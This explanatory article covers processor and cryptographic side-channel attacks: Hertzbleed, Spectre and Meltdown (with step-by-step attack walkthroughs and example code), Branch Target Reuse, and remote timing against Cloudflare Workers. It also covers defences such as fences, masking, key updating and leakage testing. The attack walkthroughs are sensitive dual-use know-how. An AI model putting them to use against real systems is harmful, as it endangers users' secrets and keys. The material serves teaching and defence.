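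Other parts of HQC leak much faster. Earlier in 2026, Velek, Rabas and Bucek recovered secret bits four at a time from a single trace of a different version of the software. Banegas and colleagues made a similar attack work on the official code. To avoid branching on a secret bit, the code turns each one into a 64-bit number that is either all ones or all zeros, and combines it with the data. This keeps the running time constant, but it also turns a one-bit difference into a 64-bit one, which is far easier to see in a power trace.

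### From power back to time

All these attackers had to get close enough to measure the device. In June 2022, Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues disclosed *Hertzbleed*, an attack that can infer power use remotely by measuring how long computations take.

Modern processors adjust their clock speed to stay within limits on power and temperature. In the formula P = α × C × V² × f, data that makes more of the circuit switch increases α. If the processor is already at its power limit, it has to lower its clock speed, *f*, usually together with the voltage, so the clock speed depends on the data.

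Constant-time code guarantees at most that a calculation takes the same number of clock cycles whatever the secret is, but the length of a cycle can still vary. Suppose a server needs three billion cycles for a series of decryptions. At 3 gigahertz, that takes one second. If a different key makes the processor use slightly less power and run at 3.01 gigahertz, it finishes about three milliseconds sooner. An attacker can detect such a difference over a network by averaging the response times of many requests, as Brumley and Boneh did with OpenSSL, without a probe or a program on the server.

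The researchers confirmed the attack on Intel and AMD processors, and Intel said all its processors were affected. Neither company planned to change how its processors adjust their speed. Both advised developers of cryptographic software to protect their code instead.

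## Why do processors leak data that their access rules protect?

The timing and power attacks described so far reveal data that the victim's program was meant to use. In January 2018, researchers published two attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, that could also read data the running code was not supposed to read, such as passwords saved in a browser. To prevent this, a program checks that a requested item lies inside the list it is reading, and the processor stops ordinary programs from reading the memory of the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. Both attacks got around these rules without needing a software bug.

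### Working ahead on a guess

Programs contain many *branches*, points where the next step depends on some value. If that value is still in main memory, fetching it can take several hundred clock cycles. Meanwhile, a modern processor saves its current state, predicts which way the branch will go and continues along that path. This is called *speculative execution*. The processor keeps the results if the prediction was right; otherwise it discards them and restores the saved state.

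The *branch predictor* makes these predictions from a record of how recent branches turned out. If a check has succeeded the last five times, the predictor will probably predict that it will succeed again. This lets the processor run far ahead of an unresolved check. In one test in *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018), the attack still worked with 188 simple instructions between the unresolved check and the instruction that leaked the data.

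After a wrong prediction, the processor reverses only the effects that a program can see directly. Designers had assumed this made wrong predictions harmless, but anything a discarded instruction loaded into the cache stays there. The early squarings in Yarom and Falkner's 2014 recordings were traces of this kind.

### Spectre in two lines

Kocher and colleagues explain the first variant of Spectre with this piece of code:

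```
if (x < array1_size)
    y = array2[array1[x] * 256];
```

Suppose the lines belong to a library or the kernel, and an attacker can choose *x*. The first line keeps her from reading past the end of `array1`. The second reads the byte at position *x* and uses it to pick a position in another array, `array2`. Multiplying the byte by 256 gives each possible value its own cache line.

The attack goes as follows:

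1. *Train the predictor.* The attacker calls the code several times with a valid *x*, so the predictor comes to expect that the check will succeed. The published demonstration made five valid calls for each malicious one.
2. *Clear the cache.* She removes `array1_size` and `array2` from the cache.
3. *Ask for the secret.* She supplies an *x* far too large, chosen so that `array1[x]` is a secret byte elsewhere in the victim's memory. The processor has to fetch `array1_size` before it can do the check, so meanwhile it runs the second line. If the secret byte is 77, the code for the letter M, it loads position 77 × 256 = 19,712 of `array2`.
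4. *Let the check fail.* The value of `array1_size` arrives, and the processor discards the second line's result. Position 19,712 stays in the cache.
5. *Time the cache.* She times a read of each of the 256 possible positions, as in Flush+Reload. Only position 19,712 is fast, so the secret byte is 77.

She then increases *x* by one and reads the next byte. If she can't read `array2` herself, she can call the code again with a valid *x* and time it. A faster run than usual suggests that the byte at position *x* in `array1` equals the secret.

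*An Analysis of Speculative Type Confusion Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2021) compares the victim's code to a "confused deputy", someone whom an outsider tricks into using their legitimate access on the outsider's behalf. The code's bounds check is correct, and a careful reviewer would have approved it.

A second variant misdirects a jump. Some jumps go to an address that the program works out as it runs, and the processor predicts this address from earlier jumps. The Intel processors that Kocher and colleagues tested used earlier jumps regardless of which program had made them. An attacker could therefore make repeated jumps in her own program to briefly send the victim's next jump to any code in the victim's memory that would leak a secret. Researchers call such code a *gadget*. Kocher and colleagues found a usable one, only two instructions long, in a standard Windows library.

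The first variant of Spectre read about 10 kilobytes a second on a Surface Pro 3 tablet, with unoptimised code. Kocher and colleagues confirmed Spectre on several generations of Intel processor, on AMD's Ryzen, and on Samsung and Qualcomm phone processors based on ARM designs. They also wrote a version in JavaScript, the language of web pages, that read private memory from the Chrome process running it. Chrome had made its clock less precise to prevent timing attacks, so they had a second thread count down continuously and used the count as a clock.

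### Meltdown and the late permission check

Meltdown doesn't need any code in the victim's program. Operating systems used to include the kernel's memory in every program's address map to make switching between programs and the kernel fast, with a permission bit that barred the program from accessing it. On Linux and macOS, the kernel's part of the map covered all of the machine's physical memory, including every other program's data.

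If a program tried to read one of these addresses, the processor fetched the value and checked the permission in parallel. It acted on a failed check only when the instruction was ready to finish. By then, the next few instructions might already have used the forbidden value to load a cache line, as in Spectre. The processor discarded the value, but the attacker could recover it by timing the cache.

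*Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) describes the attack as a race between the permission check and the attacker's instructions. An attacker who loses the race usually reads a zero, so the program tries again whenever it gets one. A forbidden read normally crashes the program, so Lipp and colleagues either caught the error or used an Intel feature that cancels a group of instructions without raising an error. The second method was faster and reached 503 kilobytes a second, with 0.02% of bytes wrong. At that rate, an attacker could copy eight gigabytes of memory in about four and a half hours. In one test, Lipp and colleagues recovered passwords from Firefox's password manager.

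| | Spectre, first variant | Meltdown |
|---|---|---|
| Rule bypassed | A check in the program | A permission check in the processor |
| Speed reported in 2018 | About 10 KB/s | 123 KB/s, or 503 KB/s with the Intel feature |
| Processors | Intel, AMD and ARM | Intel since at least 2010 |

Lipp and colleagues couldn't read kernel memory on AMD or ARM processors with their attack. They didn't rule out that a faster version would work, because a simpler test showed that these processors also ran instructions that came after an illegal read.

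Meltdown uses the cache as a covert channel because the attacker's own instructions send the secret. Spectre usually uses the cache as a side channel.

### Chips that met their specification

An *instruction set architecture* is the agreement between processor designers and programmers on which instructions a processor offers and what result each one must produce. It traditionally doesn't specify how long an instruction takes or what it leaves in the cache, so designers can build faster chips that run the same programs.

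Both attacks work on chips that keep this agreement. In Spectre, the index fails the bounds check and the program never receives the secret byte. In Meltdown, the forbidden read correctly ends in an error. An engineer who compared every register and memory location with the specification would find nothing wrong. Even constant-time code could leak, because its programmers had considered only the instructions a program officially runs.

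Meltdown is easier to design out of processors than Spectre. Lipp and colleagues suggested giving the kernel one half of all addresses and programs the other half, so that the processor could detect a forbidden address immediately. They expected this to slow the processor very little. Spectre is harder to prevent because the processor cannot distinguish a bounds check from any other branch, and processors get much of their speed from predicting branches.

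Kocher and colleagues concluded that instruction sets would have to state what a processor may and may not reveal. They regarded changes to software and *microcode*, the processor's updatable internal code, as stop-gaps until that happened.

### Repairs and new variants

Meltdown could be fixed quickly because researchers had already designed a suitable defense, KAISER, for another purpose. KAISER removes almost all of the kernel's memory from the address maps of ordinary programs, so a forbidden read can't fetch it. Versions of it went into Linux, Windows and macOS. KAISER doesn't stop Spectre, which uses code that already has access to the secret.

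A year later, *Fallout* (Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues, 2019) reported a related leak in the *store buffer*, a small queue for values on their way to memory. An ordinary program could use the leak to reconstruct data that the kernel had just written. Nobody had examined this part of the processor for such leaks before.

The second variant of Spectre led to a longer series of repairs. Processor makers tried to stop one program from training the predictions used by another. One measure was a new command, the *indirect branch prediction barrier* (IBPB), meant to erase stored jump predictions. In 2024, Wikner's *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* showed that faulty microcode on two Intel core designs left some predictions in place. Intel has since had to correct the barrier on its newer Lion Cove cores as well.

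Even perfect separation between programs would not have been enough. *Training Solo*, a paper from the VUSec research group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, showed that an attacker can get the victim to train its own predictor, so the training never has to cross from one program to another. In August 2026 The Hacker News reported an attack in which an ordinary Linux program times a hardware interrupt to arrive after the processor has cleaned its predictor but before the kernel uses it. The interrupt spoils the predictor again.

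New kinds of prediction have also created new leaks. Some Apple processors predict which address a program will read next, or what value it will find there. Two attacks from January 2025, SLAP and FLOP, exploited these predictions and could leak sensitive information from Safari and Chrome, according to The Hacker News.

### Old predictions for new code

In September 2026, VUSec in Amsterdam and researchers at Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Italy published *Branch Target Reuse*, another attack on jump prediction. It targets *just-in-time compilers*, which translate a program into processor instructions while it runs. Browsers use them for JavaScript, and Linux uses one for small filter programs that ordinary users can load into the kernel.

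These compilers constantly replace old code with new code in the same memory. The processor makes sure it runs the new instructions, but it may keep a jump prediction that pointed into the old ones. The attacker loads and runs one filter, so the processor records where it starts. She then replaces it with a second filter that partly covers the same memory. At the next jump, the processor briefly runs the second filter from the first one's starting point, which may be in the middle of an instruction.

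The attacker hides a gadget in the numerical constants of the second filter. These constants are harmless as numbers, but the processor treats them as instructions if it starts reading at a particular byte, much as "notable" becomes "table" when read from its third letter.

VUSec used this to read the scrambled root password from a Linux machine with all the default defences on. The attack leaks 8 bytes a second. Copying eight gigabytes at that speed would take more than 30 years, but a memory address is only 8 bytes long, so the attacker can follow one address a second through the kernel's list of running programs until she reaches the right page.

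TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks* gives an expected leakage rate for the attack of 5.7 kilobytes a second on Intel's Raptor Cove cores and 5.4 on Lion Cove. These rates are about 700 times that of the demonstrated attack, so they are better treated as estimates of how fast data could leak than as the speed of an actual attack.

The attacker must already be able to run code on the machine, according to Linuxiac's *New Spectre-v2 BTR Attack Can Leak Linux Kernel Memory*, and the complete attack works only on Intel processors. However, Phoronix's *Branch Target Reuse, BTR* reports that the researchers found the underlying behaviour on every Intel, AMD and Arm processor they evaluated. In Firefox, they produced only a proof of concept, with an estimated leak rate of tens of bytes a second. In Oracle's GraalVM, which runs programs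 in several languages, other system activity erased the predictions before the researchers could use them.

The processor makers replied that software should use an existing barrier. Linux now erases stored predictions on all cores when a new filter reuses the memory of a filter that has already run. Oracle places new code at random locations. Mozilla considered using the barrier in Firefox but prioritized putting different websites in separate processes.

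### Borrowing a clock

Most of these attacks need to time cache accesses, so one defence is to take away the clock. Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' programs on its servers, did this because it puts thousands of customers in one process to save time and memory, which would make a successful Spectre attack very damaging. Each program's clock stands still while the program computes and moves only when the program sends or receives data. Programs also can't start a second thread to count time.

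An earlier attack on this design leaked only 120 bits an hour. In 2026, Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues, in *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, raised this to as much as 12 bits a second on Cloudflare's live service, with the company's cooperation. At that rate, a 200-character login token would leak in a little over two minutes instead of 13 hours.

The program gets the time from another computer, runs the Spectre code, and gets the time again. That clock was accurate to about a millisecond, while the difference between a cached and an uncached read is less than a tenth of a microsecond. The program therefore had to make the difference more than 10,000 times as large. It uses a sequence of reads in which one item's presence in the cache determines whether many later reads are fast or slow, and repeats the sequence until the total delay is long enough to measure. The attack also worked with a timer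 more than 1,200 kilometres away.

Cloudflare had a second defence that looked for programs with suspicious patterns of wrong predictions and moved them to a separate process. It relied on the attack being too slow to steal anything useful in 30 seconds, the normal limit for one run. Schwarzl and colleagues found a feature that let a single run continue for more than 20 hours. Handling the messages from the remote clock also changed the measurements the defence used, so the attack looked less suspicious.

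The researchers attacked only their own programs, and Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness. Cloudflare has since improved the detector and added hardware protection that separates customers' memory within a process.

### A leak with no obvious software repair

Some processor leaks don't depend on prediction. In August 2026, researchers at Germany's Helmholtz Center for Information Security disclosed LoongLeak, a flaw in processors from the Chinese company Loongson. SC Media's *Loongson processors vulnerable to LoongLeak cache attack* (2026) reports that an ordinary program, even one running inside a virtual machine, can use the flaw to extract disk encryption keys and password hashes from other programs and the operating system.

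According to a short summary by zkSecurity, the LoongLeak flaw moves data from the cache into the registers used for floating-point and vector arithmetic. If that is right, the attacker reads the data directly instead of inferring it from timing, which makes LoongLeak closer to an ordinary hardware bug than to Spectre.

SC Media says software can't repair the flaw. Owners have to replace the processor or turn off hyperthreading, which lets one core run two programs at once. Loongson has fixed the problem in its 3A6000 model with little loss of speed.

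### What the defences cost

The simplest defence against the first variant of Spectre is a *fence*, an instruction that makes the processor wait until earlier checks are complete. A programmer could put one between the two lines of the example. It is harder to know where else fences are needed. Protecting only the code that handles secrets isn't enough, because any other code in the same process might read those secrets speculatively.

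A compiler can add a fence after every branch, but this makes programs much slower. *dfence* (Davoli, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) cites an overhead of about 300% on a standard set of test programs, which means they take about four times as long to run.

*Speculative load hardening* slows programs less. The program keeps a mask that is all ones while its branches have been predicted correctly and becomes all zeros after a wrong prediction. It combines this mask with each value that could leak, so a wrongly predicted read supplies zero instead of the secret. Protecting every branch this way still adds about 150% to the running time of the same test programs. It also doesn't cover cases where the processor wrongly predicts that a read is unaffected by an earlier write, because the software can't detect such mistakes. Intel processors have a setting that turns this prediction off, but using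 it slowed some of Davoli and colleagues' own cryptographic tests by up to 56%.

Their alternative is a new instruction, `dfence`, that makes the processor hold back a single value until it is no longer speculative. In the example, the code would become:

```
if (x < array1_size)
    v = array1[x];
    dfence v;
    y = array2[v * 256];
```

(All three indented lines belong to the `if`.) The processor can still predict the result of the check and read `array1[x]` early, but it can't use *v* to load a position in `array2` until the check has succeeded. Other instructions can continue. The average slowdown was below 1% for cryptographic programs on Proteus, an experimental processor, so it isn't directly comparable with the 150% and 300%.

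### Proving that code doesn't leak

A programmer can still forget a `dfence`, so Davoli and colleagues built a checker that labels each value "public" or "secret" twice, once for normal execution and once for speculative execution. In the example, the byte read from `array1` is public in normal execution, but in speculative execution it could be any byte in the victim's memory, so its speculative label is "secret". The `dfence` changes that label to "public". The checker accepts a memory read only if both labels of its address are "public", so it rejects the original two lines and accepts the new version.

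Davoli and colleagues proved that if a program passes the checker, it doesn't leak secrets through the kinds of speculation the researchers modelled. The guarantee depends on a contract between hardware and software, in which the processor's makers must list which instructions can reveal the values they handle and implement `dfence` correctly, and programmers must mark their secrets. The researchers also tested their processor by running programs with different secrets and looking for differences an attacker could observe.

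The proof excludes power measurements and Hertzbleed, and it assumes that other defences deal with the second variant of Spectre. A separate project, *SpecIBT* (2026), offers formally verified protection against misdirected jumps. *SpecIBT* notes that Spectre attacks still sometimes succeed against the Linux kernel after years of work by many developers, and attributes this to programming mistakes, poor compromises between security and speed, and overly optimistic assumptions about attackers.

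### Is prediction itself the problem?

There is a good case that leaks are inherent in executing instructions early. A predictor is useful only if past behaviour changes what the processor does next, and work done early always uses some shared part of the chip. Kocher and colleagues pointed out that protecting the cache wouldn't be enough, because a discarded multiplication can keep the multiplier busy and delay the next one by an amount that depends on a secret. Designers could turn off early execution altogether, but Lipp and colleagues thought the loss of speed would be devastating. Since 2018, researchers have kept finding leaks in the predictors that makers add, which also fits this view.

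A wrong prediction leaks a secret only if the secret reaches an instruction with a visible effect before the processor corrects its mistake. `dfence` blocks that step and leaves prediction on. Many of the failed repairs also had more ordinary causes, such as faulty microcode or a barrier in the wrong place. In Branch Target Reuse, for example, the processors already had a command for erasing old predictions, but nothing made clear that the kernel had to use it when replacing a filter. A precise contract could have specified this in advance.

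However, a contract helps only if the chip meets it, and Intel's barrier didn't do what Intel said it would. VUSec has released tests for branch predictors that can catch some of these faults, but tests can't check every sequence of events inside a modern processor. A new predictor may also leak in a way the contract doesn't cover.

Contracts therefore look most promising for cryptographic code, which is short and written by people who know which values are secret. Nobody has marked every secret in a browser, where almost anything in memory might be private. Browser makers have mostly turned to running sites in separate processes, so that a malicious page can't reach another site's data. The kernel is harder to protect this way, because it runs code on behalf of every program and usually has all of the machine's memory mapped into its address space.

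## Can designers close the channels?

Moving websites into separate processes keeps an attacker's code away from the secret. This doesn't help a smart card, because the attacker may own the card and can measure it for as long as she likes. Its designers have to change the computation so that her measurements reveal less. They can make the device behave the same way whatever the secret is, randomise the values it handles, or replace the secret before anyone has collected enough measurements to recover it. These methods usually make a channel much harder to exploit but don't close it, and they make the device slower, increase the chip's area or make it less convenient to use.

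### Making every run look the same

Written as constant-time code, the PIN lock's check could look like this:

```
diff = 0
for each digit i:
    diff = diff OR (guess[i] XOR pin[i])
accept if diff = 0
```

The lock now compares all four digits for every guess, so the burglar can't find out which digit was wrong by timing it. This takes almost four times as many comparisons as the old lock, which needed only about 1.1 on average for a random guess. Other changes add more work. A program that looks up a secret position in a table can hide the position from a cache attack by reading all 256 entries and keeping the one it needs, but this takes 256 reads instead of one.

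The method also relies on the compiler and the processor, as KyberSlash and Spectre showed. It does not equalise power consumption, and Hertzbleed turned differences in power back into differences in time.

Designers can also try to equalise power consumption. Sanjaya and colleagues list *dual-rail encoding* among the defences. Two wires carry each bit, one with its value and the other with the opposite. If the circuit resets both wires to 0 between values, exactly one of them rises each time, whether the bit is 0 or 1. This takes at least twice as many wires, and one wire of each pair switches in every cycle. The two wires also have to match electrically, because any small mismatch leaks information about the bit. Engineers had the same problem with the ten-wire teletypewriter in the 1950s.

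Another approach is to make the signal smaller. When a circuit charges a wire abruptly to voltage *V*, it loses ½*CV*² as heat and radiation, where *C* is the wire's capacitance. *From the Two-Capacitor Paradox to Electromagnetic Side-Channel Mitigation in Digital Circuits* (Singh, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) proposes *adiabatic charging*, which raises the voltage gradually over a time *T*. By the paper's approximation, the heat then falls in proportion to 1/*T* and the radiated energy to 1/*T*². Charging ten times more slowly would cut the radiated energy to a hundredth and the signal's strength to a tenth. An eavesdropper with the same background noise would need roughly a hundred times as many traces, but the circuit would be much slower. Singh and colleagues have only analysed the method and haven't built the hardware.

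### Blinding

A device that randomises the values it computes with can still leak information, but only about numbers that change every time. The blinding in GnuPG and OpenSSL randomises only the message. The secret exponent stays the same, so an attacker who can tell multiplications from squarings in a power trace can still read the exponent.

Designers can also blind the exponent. In RSA, adding any multiple of a certain secret number, φ(*n*), to the exponent doesn't change the result. For the toy modulus *n* = 33, φ(*n*) is 20, so the exponents 7, 27 and 47 all decrypt a message correctly. In binary they are 111, 11011 and 101111, so each produces a different sequence of operations. If the device picks a new multiple for each decryption, an attacker can't average many traces of the same exponent. The blinded exponent is slightly longer, which makes decryption slower.

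But an attacker who can read the whole sequence from one clean trace doesn't need to average. If she reads 27 instead of 7, she can decrypt with 27.

### Splitting a secret into shares

*Share-based masking* extends this idea to every secret value inside a cipher. The device splits a value *x* into random parts, called *shares*, such that

x = x₁ XOR x₂ XOR x₃.

The device picks *x*₁ and *x*₂ at random and calculates *x*₃ to make the equation true. If *x* is 1011 and the random shares are 0110 and 1100, the third share is 0001. The next time it handles the same value, it picks new shares.

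Any two of the three shares reveal nothing about *x*, for the same reason that a one-time key hides a message. Averaging the readings of one share over many traces doesn't help, because each share is equally likely to take any value. The observer has to combine readings of all three shares from the same trace, and the noise in each reading makes the combination much less reliable.

Suppose a one-bit secret is split into random shares that XOR to the secret, and each reading lets an attacker guess one share correctly 56% of the time, which gives her about 0.01 bit of information. With two shares, she XORs her two guesses. The result is right when both guesses are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.56² + 0.44² = 50.7% of the time. With three shares, she is right about 50.1% of the time, barely better than chance.

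If one ignores constants, the information from the shares multiplies. The information bound on power attacks then gives the minimum number of traces for an 8-bit value:

| Shares | Information per trace | Minimum traces | Products in each masked multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no masking) | 0.01 bit | 800 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0001 bit | 80,000 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.000001 bit | 8 million | 9 |

*Towards Sound Approaches to Counteract Power-Analysis Attacks* (Chari, Jutla and colleagues, 1999) first proved this exponential growth, for attacks that predict a single bit. An attacker may be able to collect even 8 million traces on fast hardware. The researchers who attacked AES on an FPGA captured 65,536 encryptions in one recording, so 8 million would take about 120 such recordings.

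The last column shows why designers don't simply use 20 shares. To XOR two masked values, a device can XOR the matching shares. To multiply them, it has to multiply every share of one by every share of the other, then add up the products without exposing a secret. With two shares, for example, adding *x*₁*y*₁ to *x*₁*y*₂ gives *x*₁*y*, which contains the unprotected secret *y*. Devices avoid this by mixing in fresh random numbers, which take time to generate. Doubling the number of shares therefore roughly quadruples the work of multiplication, while roughly squaring the number of traces an attacker needs.

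### Noise and independence

Duc, Faust and Standaert, in *Making Masking Security Proofs Concrete* (2015), turned the pattern in the table into a conjecture. If each of *d* shares leaks at most MI bits, the attacker needs about

m ≈ c / MIᵈ

measurements, where *c* is a small constant that depends on how certain she wants to be. This holds only if the readings are noisy enough and each reading depends on only one share.

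Without noise, masking can fail however many shares there are. Suppose an observer can read the exact Hamming weight of each share. In the example above, the shares 0110, 1100 and 0001 have weights 2, 2 and 1, which add up to 5. An odd total means that *x* also has an odd number of ones, as 1011 does, because XOR removes ones only in pairs. The observer therefore learns one bit about *x* from every set of shares. In simulations, Duc and colleagues found that masking began to work as predicted once the variance caused by the data was below about a tenth of the variance caused by noise.

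The second condition is harder to meet because chips can recombine shares by accident. If a processor loads *x*₂ into a register that still holds *x*₁, the power it uses depends on how many bits change. That number is the Hamming weight of *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, which with two shares is the Hamming weight of the secret. The power trace therefore leaks information about the secret even though the program never computes it.

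In hardware, the usual cause is a *glitch*. *aLEAKator* (2025) explains that signals reach a gate at slightly different times, so its output may flip back and forth before it settles. If the inputs carry different shares, the number of flips can depend on the combination of shares. Electrical coupling between neighbouring wires can have a similar effect. Some masking schemes resist glitches by keeping certain shares out of the same part of the circuit, but this takes more area or time.

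Duc and colleagues simulated two-share masking with a small flaw that made each reading depend slightly on both shares. The flaw mattered more as the noise increased, because a tenfold increase in noise variance cuts the information from two independent readings by a factor of about 100, but cuts the information from the flaw by a factor of only about ten. With enough noise, an attacker can ignore the masking and exploit the flaw. A flawed design may still be considerably better than an unmasked one, and they offered ways to estimate by how much.

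### From conjecture to proof

*A Nearly Tight Proof of Duc et al.'s Conjectured Security Bound* (Masure, Rioul and Standaert, 2022) proves a lower bound on the number of traces an attack needs. As conjectured, the bound is inversely proportional to the product of the shares' leakages. For a byte, however, it is lower than the idealised bound by a factor of about 256, and by a further factor of about 1.4 for each share after the first. With three shares, this reduces 8 million traces to about 16,000, up to a fixed constant factor. Duc and colleagues suspected that the factor of 256 came from the proof method rather than any real attack, but a designer who wants a guarantee can't rely on that.

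A year later, *Maximal Leakage of Masked Implementations Using Mrs. Gerber's Lemma for Min-Entropy* (Béguinot, Liu and colleagues, 2023) bounded the success of any attack for any number of shares. Both results cover the leakage from one masked value, but a cipher handles thousands of them. *Prouff & Rivain's Formal Security Proof of Masking, Revisited*, by Masure and Standaert, extended the bounds to a whole cipher. They had to assume that the device leaks nothing while it replaces old shares with new ones, which they admit is unrealistic. Other researchers also found two errors in the version published in 2023. Masure and Standaert fixed one by changing a theorem, and removed the section containing the other because they saw no way to fix it.

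### Changing the key

A designer can also accept the leak and limit how many times each key is used. If each trace reveals 0.01 bit about a key byte and the device uses the key only ten times, an attacker gets at most 0.1 of the 8 bits. The device then scrambles the key into a new one with a *hash function*, which makes every bit of the new key depend on every bit of the old one.

The leaks still add up in principle. All the later keys follow from the first, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power could combine every trace. But a real attacker relies on guessing one byte at a time, and after the hash each byte of the new key depends on all 16 bytes of the old one, so to combine traces from different keys she would have to guess the entire key at once.

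*Leakage-resilient cryptography* designs whole schemes around this idea and proves them secure as long as each step leaks only a limited amount. The proofs have to rule out leaks of future keys. If each step could leak one bit of any calculation on the device's whole state, an attacker could collect every bit of a 128-bit key over 128 steps and have all of it by the time the device used it. Some designs prevent this by storing the state in two halves and working on them in turn. Each step can then leak information about only one half, and calculating a future key takes both.

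Changing keys is inconvenient because both sides have to stay synchronized. If one message goes missing, the receiver has to work out how many updates it has missed. A web server can't change its RSA key after every connection, because browsers rely on a certificate for the matching public key. A new key also doesn't help against an attacker who needs only one trace, as in the fastest attacks on HQC. An attacker who can reset the device to an earlier state can record traces of the same key as often as she likes.

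### What the proofs assume

The two-halves design works only if the idle half leaks nothing. In 2004, Micali and Reyzin had made it an axiom that computation, and only computation, leaks information. The assumption was sensible at the time because chips used most of their power to switch bits.

In 2008, Halderman, Schoen and colleagues published the *cold-boot attack*, which reads keys from idle memory. Ordinary memory chips hold their contents for seconds after losing power, and for minutes if chilled. The researchers cut the power to a computer, restarted it with a small program that copied the memory, and found disk-encryption keys in the copy. They corrected faded bits using other values that the encryption software had derived from the key and stored. Copying the memory this way gives an attacker both halves of the state at once.

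The axiom has also become less accurate for power consumption. Transistors let through a little current even when they aren't switching. Sanjaya and colleagues say that as transistors have shrunk, this idle power has become comparable to switching power in many kinds of device.

Masking proofs often use a different assumption, the *t-probing model*, in which an observer can read up to *t* wires exactly and learns nothing from the others. *Formal Verification of Probing Security via Conditional Independence* (2026) describes the usual security test in this model. For any *t* wires the observer might choose, someone who knows at most *t* of the input shares must be able to produce imitation readings that look just like the real ones. If the secret is split into *t* + 1 shares, knowing *t* of them reveals nothing about it, so the real readings can't reveal anything either.

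*Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020) challenges the assumption that an attacker can read only a limited number of wires. It presents an attack that scans a chip with a laser and captures the contents of all its registers in a single snapshot. Splitting a secret into more shares does little to protect it from an attacker who can read all of them. The attack requires physical access and expensive equipment, so it matters much more for some devices than for others.

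Computers can now check some masking proofs, which guards against errors like the two that Masure and Standaert had to correct. This checking doesn't make a proof's assumptions more accurate. *From Finite Enumeration to Universal Proof* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof for masking with two shares and leaves glitches as an open problem.

### Testing for leaks

A manufacturer can also measure the finished device, which includes any glitches and coupling that the proof left out. Trying every possible attack is impractical, so evaluators usually ask whether the measurements depend on the data at all. In the *fixed-versus-random* test, the device encrypts the same message many times and random messages many times, all with the same key. At each moment in the trace, the evaluator calculates

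t = (m₀ − m₁) / √(s₀²/n₀ + s₁²/n₁),

where *m* is the average reading in each group, *s*² is its variance and *n* is the number of traces. If *t* is above 4.5 or below −4.5 anywhere, the device fails.

In *Side-Channel Leakage Assessment of an FPGA-Based AES-256 Implementation Using TVLA*, Waszkiewicz (2026) applied this test to AES with a 256-bit key. He collected 20,000 traces per configuration and interleaved the two kinds of message so that gradual changes, such as in temperature, would affect both equally. The power readings crossed the threshold at 84 points and the electromagnetic readings at 10, so the implementation failed ISO/IEC 17825, the international standard for such tests. The test detects a difference in the readings but not a way to use it, so this failure doesn't mean that an attacker could recover the key from 20,000 traces.

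A pass is harder to interpret. A single point with no leak would stay within the threshold 99.999% of the time, but that isn't the probability that a device which passes is safe. *POLARIS* (2025) repeats the common misreading that such a device is protected with 99.999% confidence.

Suppose the two averages differ by 0.5 units and individual readings have a standard deviation of 10. With 10,000 traces in each group, *t* is about 3.5 and the device passes, but with 20,000 in each, *t* is 5 and it fails. *Rosita* (2019) reports that the 2016 edition of the standard specified 10,000 traces at one security level and 100,000 at the next, so a device with this leak could pass at the lower level. *Mitigating Power Attacks through Fine-Grained Instruction Reordering* (2021) warns that passing with a given number of traces doesn't prove a device is secure against an attacker who has that many, since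 an attacker with a better leakage model may need far fewer.

The result also depends on the fixed message, as *Rosita++* (2021) notes, because some messages happen to produce values close to the random average.

The basic test compares only averages, and masking can leave a leak that doesn't affect them. For example, suppose a device splits a one-bit secret into two shares, handles both at once, and draws one unit of current for each 1. If the secret is 0, the shares are 00 or 11, and the current is 0 or 2. If the secret is 1, the shares are 01 or 10, and the current is always 1. The average is 1 in both cases, so the device passes, even though the current varies only when the secret is 0. Evaluators can look for this with a *t*-test on the squared deviations, or with Pearson's χ² test, which *Beyond TVLA* (2026) describes as able to detect differences beyond the average. If the device handles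 the shares at different moments, evaluators have to test combinations of moments, and a trace of 10,000 points has about 50 million pairs.

Testing more points also produces more false alarms, and so does checking the results while traces are still being collected. In *The Price of Peeking*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) measured the effect of repeated checking on real recordings of ML-KEM with randomly assigned labels, so any leak detected was a false alarm. Checking once at the end raised a false alarm in at most 4.7% of trials, while checking repeatedly did so in 2.7% to 12.9%. They also tried a test that stays valid however often the evaluator checks. To detect weak leaks, it needed about 1.7 to 2.4 times as many traces as a comparable test with a fixed number of traces. When the leak was strong, the evaluator could typically stop after 2% to 8% of a budget of 4,096 traces.

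## What must an observer know in advance, and does better analysis extract more?

A leakage test can show that a device's readings depend on its data, but an attacker must already know a good deal to recover the key from those readings. In most of the successful attacks, the attacker knew the algorithm, had a small set of possible answers to choose from, saw the device use the same secret many times, and could check whether her result was right.

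### Removing one requirement at a time

The correlation attack on AES uses all four. The attacker guesses a key byte, predicts the power consumption for each message and compares her predictions with the measurements.

Suppose the device used a secret table instead of the public S-box. The observer could still measure the average power for each message byte and work out how many of each output's bits are ones. But whatever key byte she guessed, some rearrangement of the table would produce the same outputs, so all 256 guesses would fit equally well, however many traces she collected.

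If the first value the observer could measure depended on four key bytes instead of one, she would have to test about 4.3 billion guesses against the traces, which is slow but possible. If it depended on all 16 bytes, she would have to guess the whole key at once.

If the device switched to an unrelated random key after every encryption, the observer would get only one trace per key. At a correlation of 0.1, a trace reveals at most about 0.007 bits of an 8-bit key byte, so her best guess would be hardly better than a random one.

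The check matters when the traces leave some doubt. Suppose that for each of the key's 16 bytes, the right value has a 90% chance of ranking first and a 99% chance of ranking in the top two. If these chances are independent, all 16 first choices are right only 19% of the time, and without a check she can do no better than guess that combination. With a known message and its encrypted form, she can try all 65,536 combinations of the top two values, and finds the key 85% of the time. *Characterisation and Estimation of the Key* therefore treats the chance of finding a whole key as depending on both the number of traces and the computing power available for trying candidates.

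### Practising on a twin

An attacker who can't record the target many times may be able to record an identical device instead. This is called a profiled attack. Bernstein's attack on AES is one example, and the best-known version comes from *Template Attacks* (Chari, Rao and Rohatgi, 2002).

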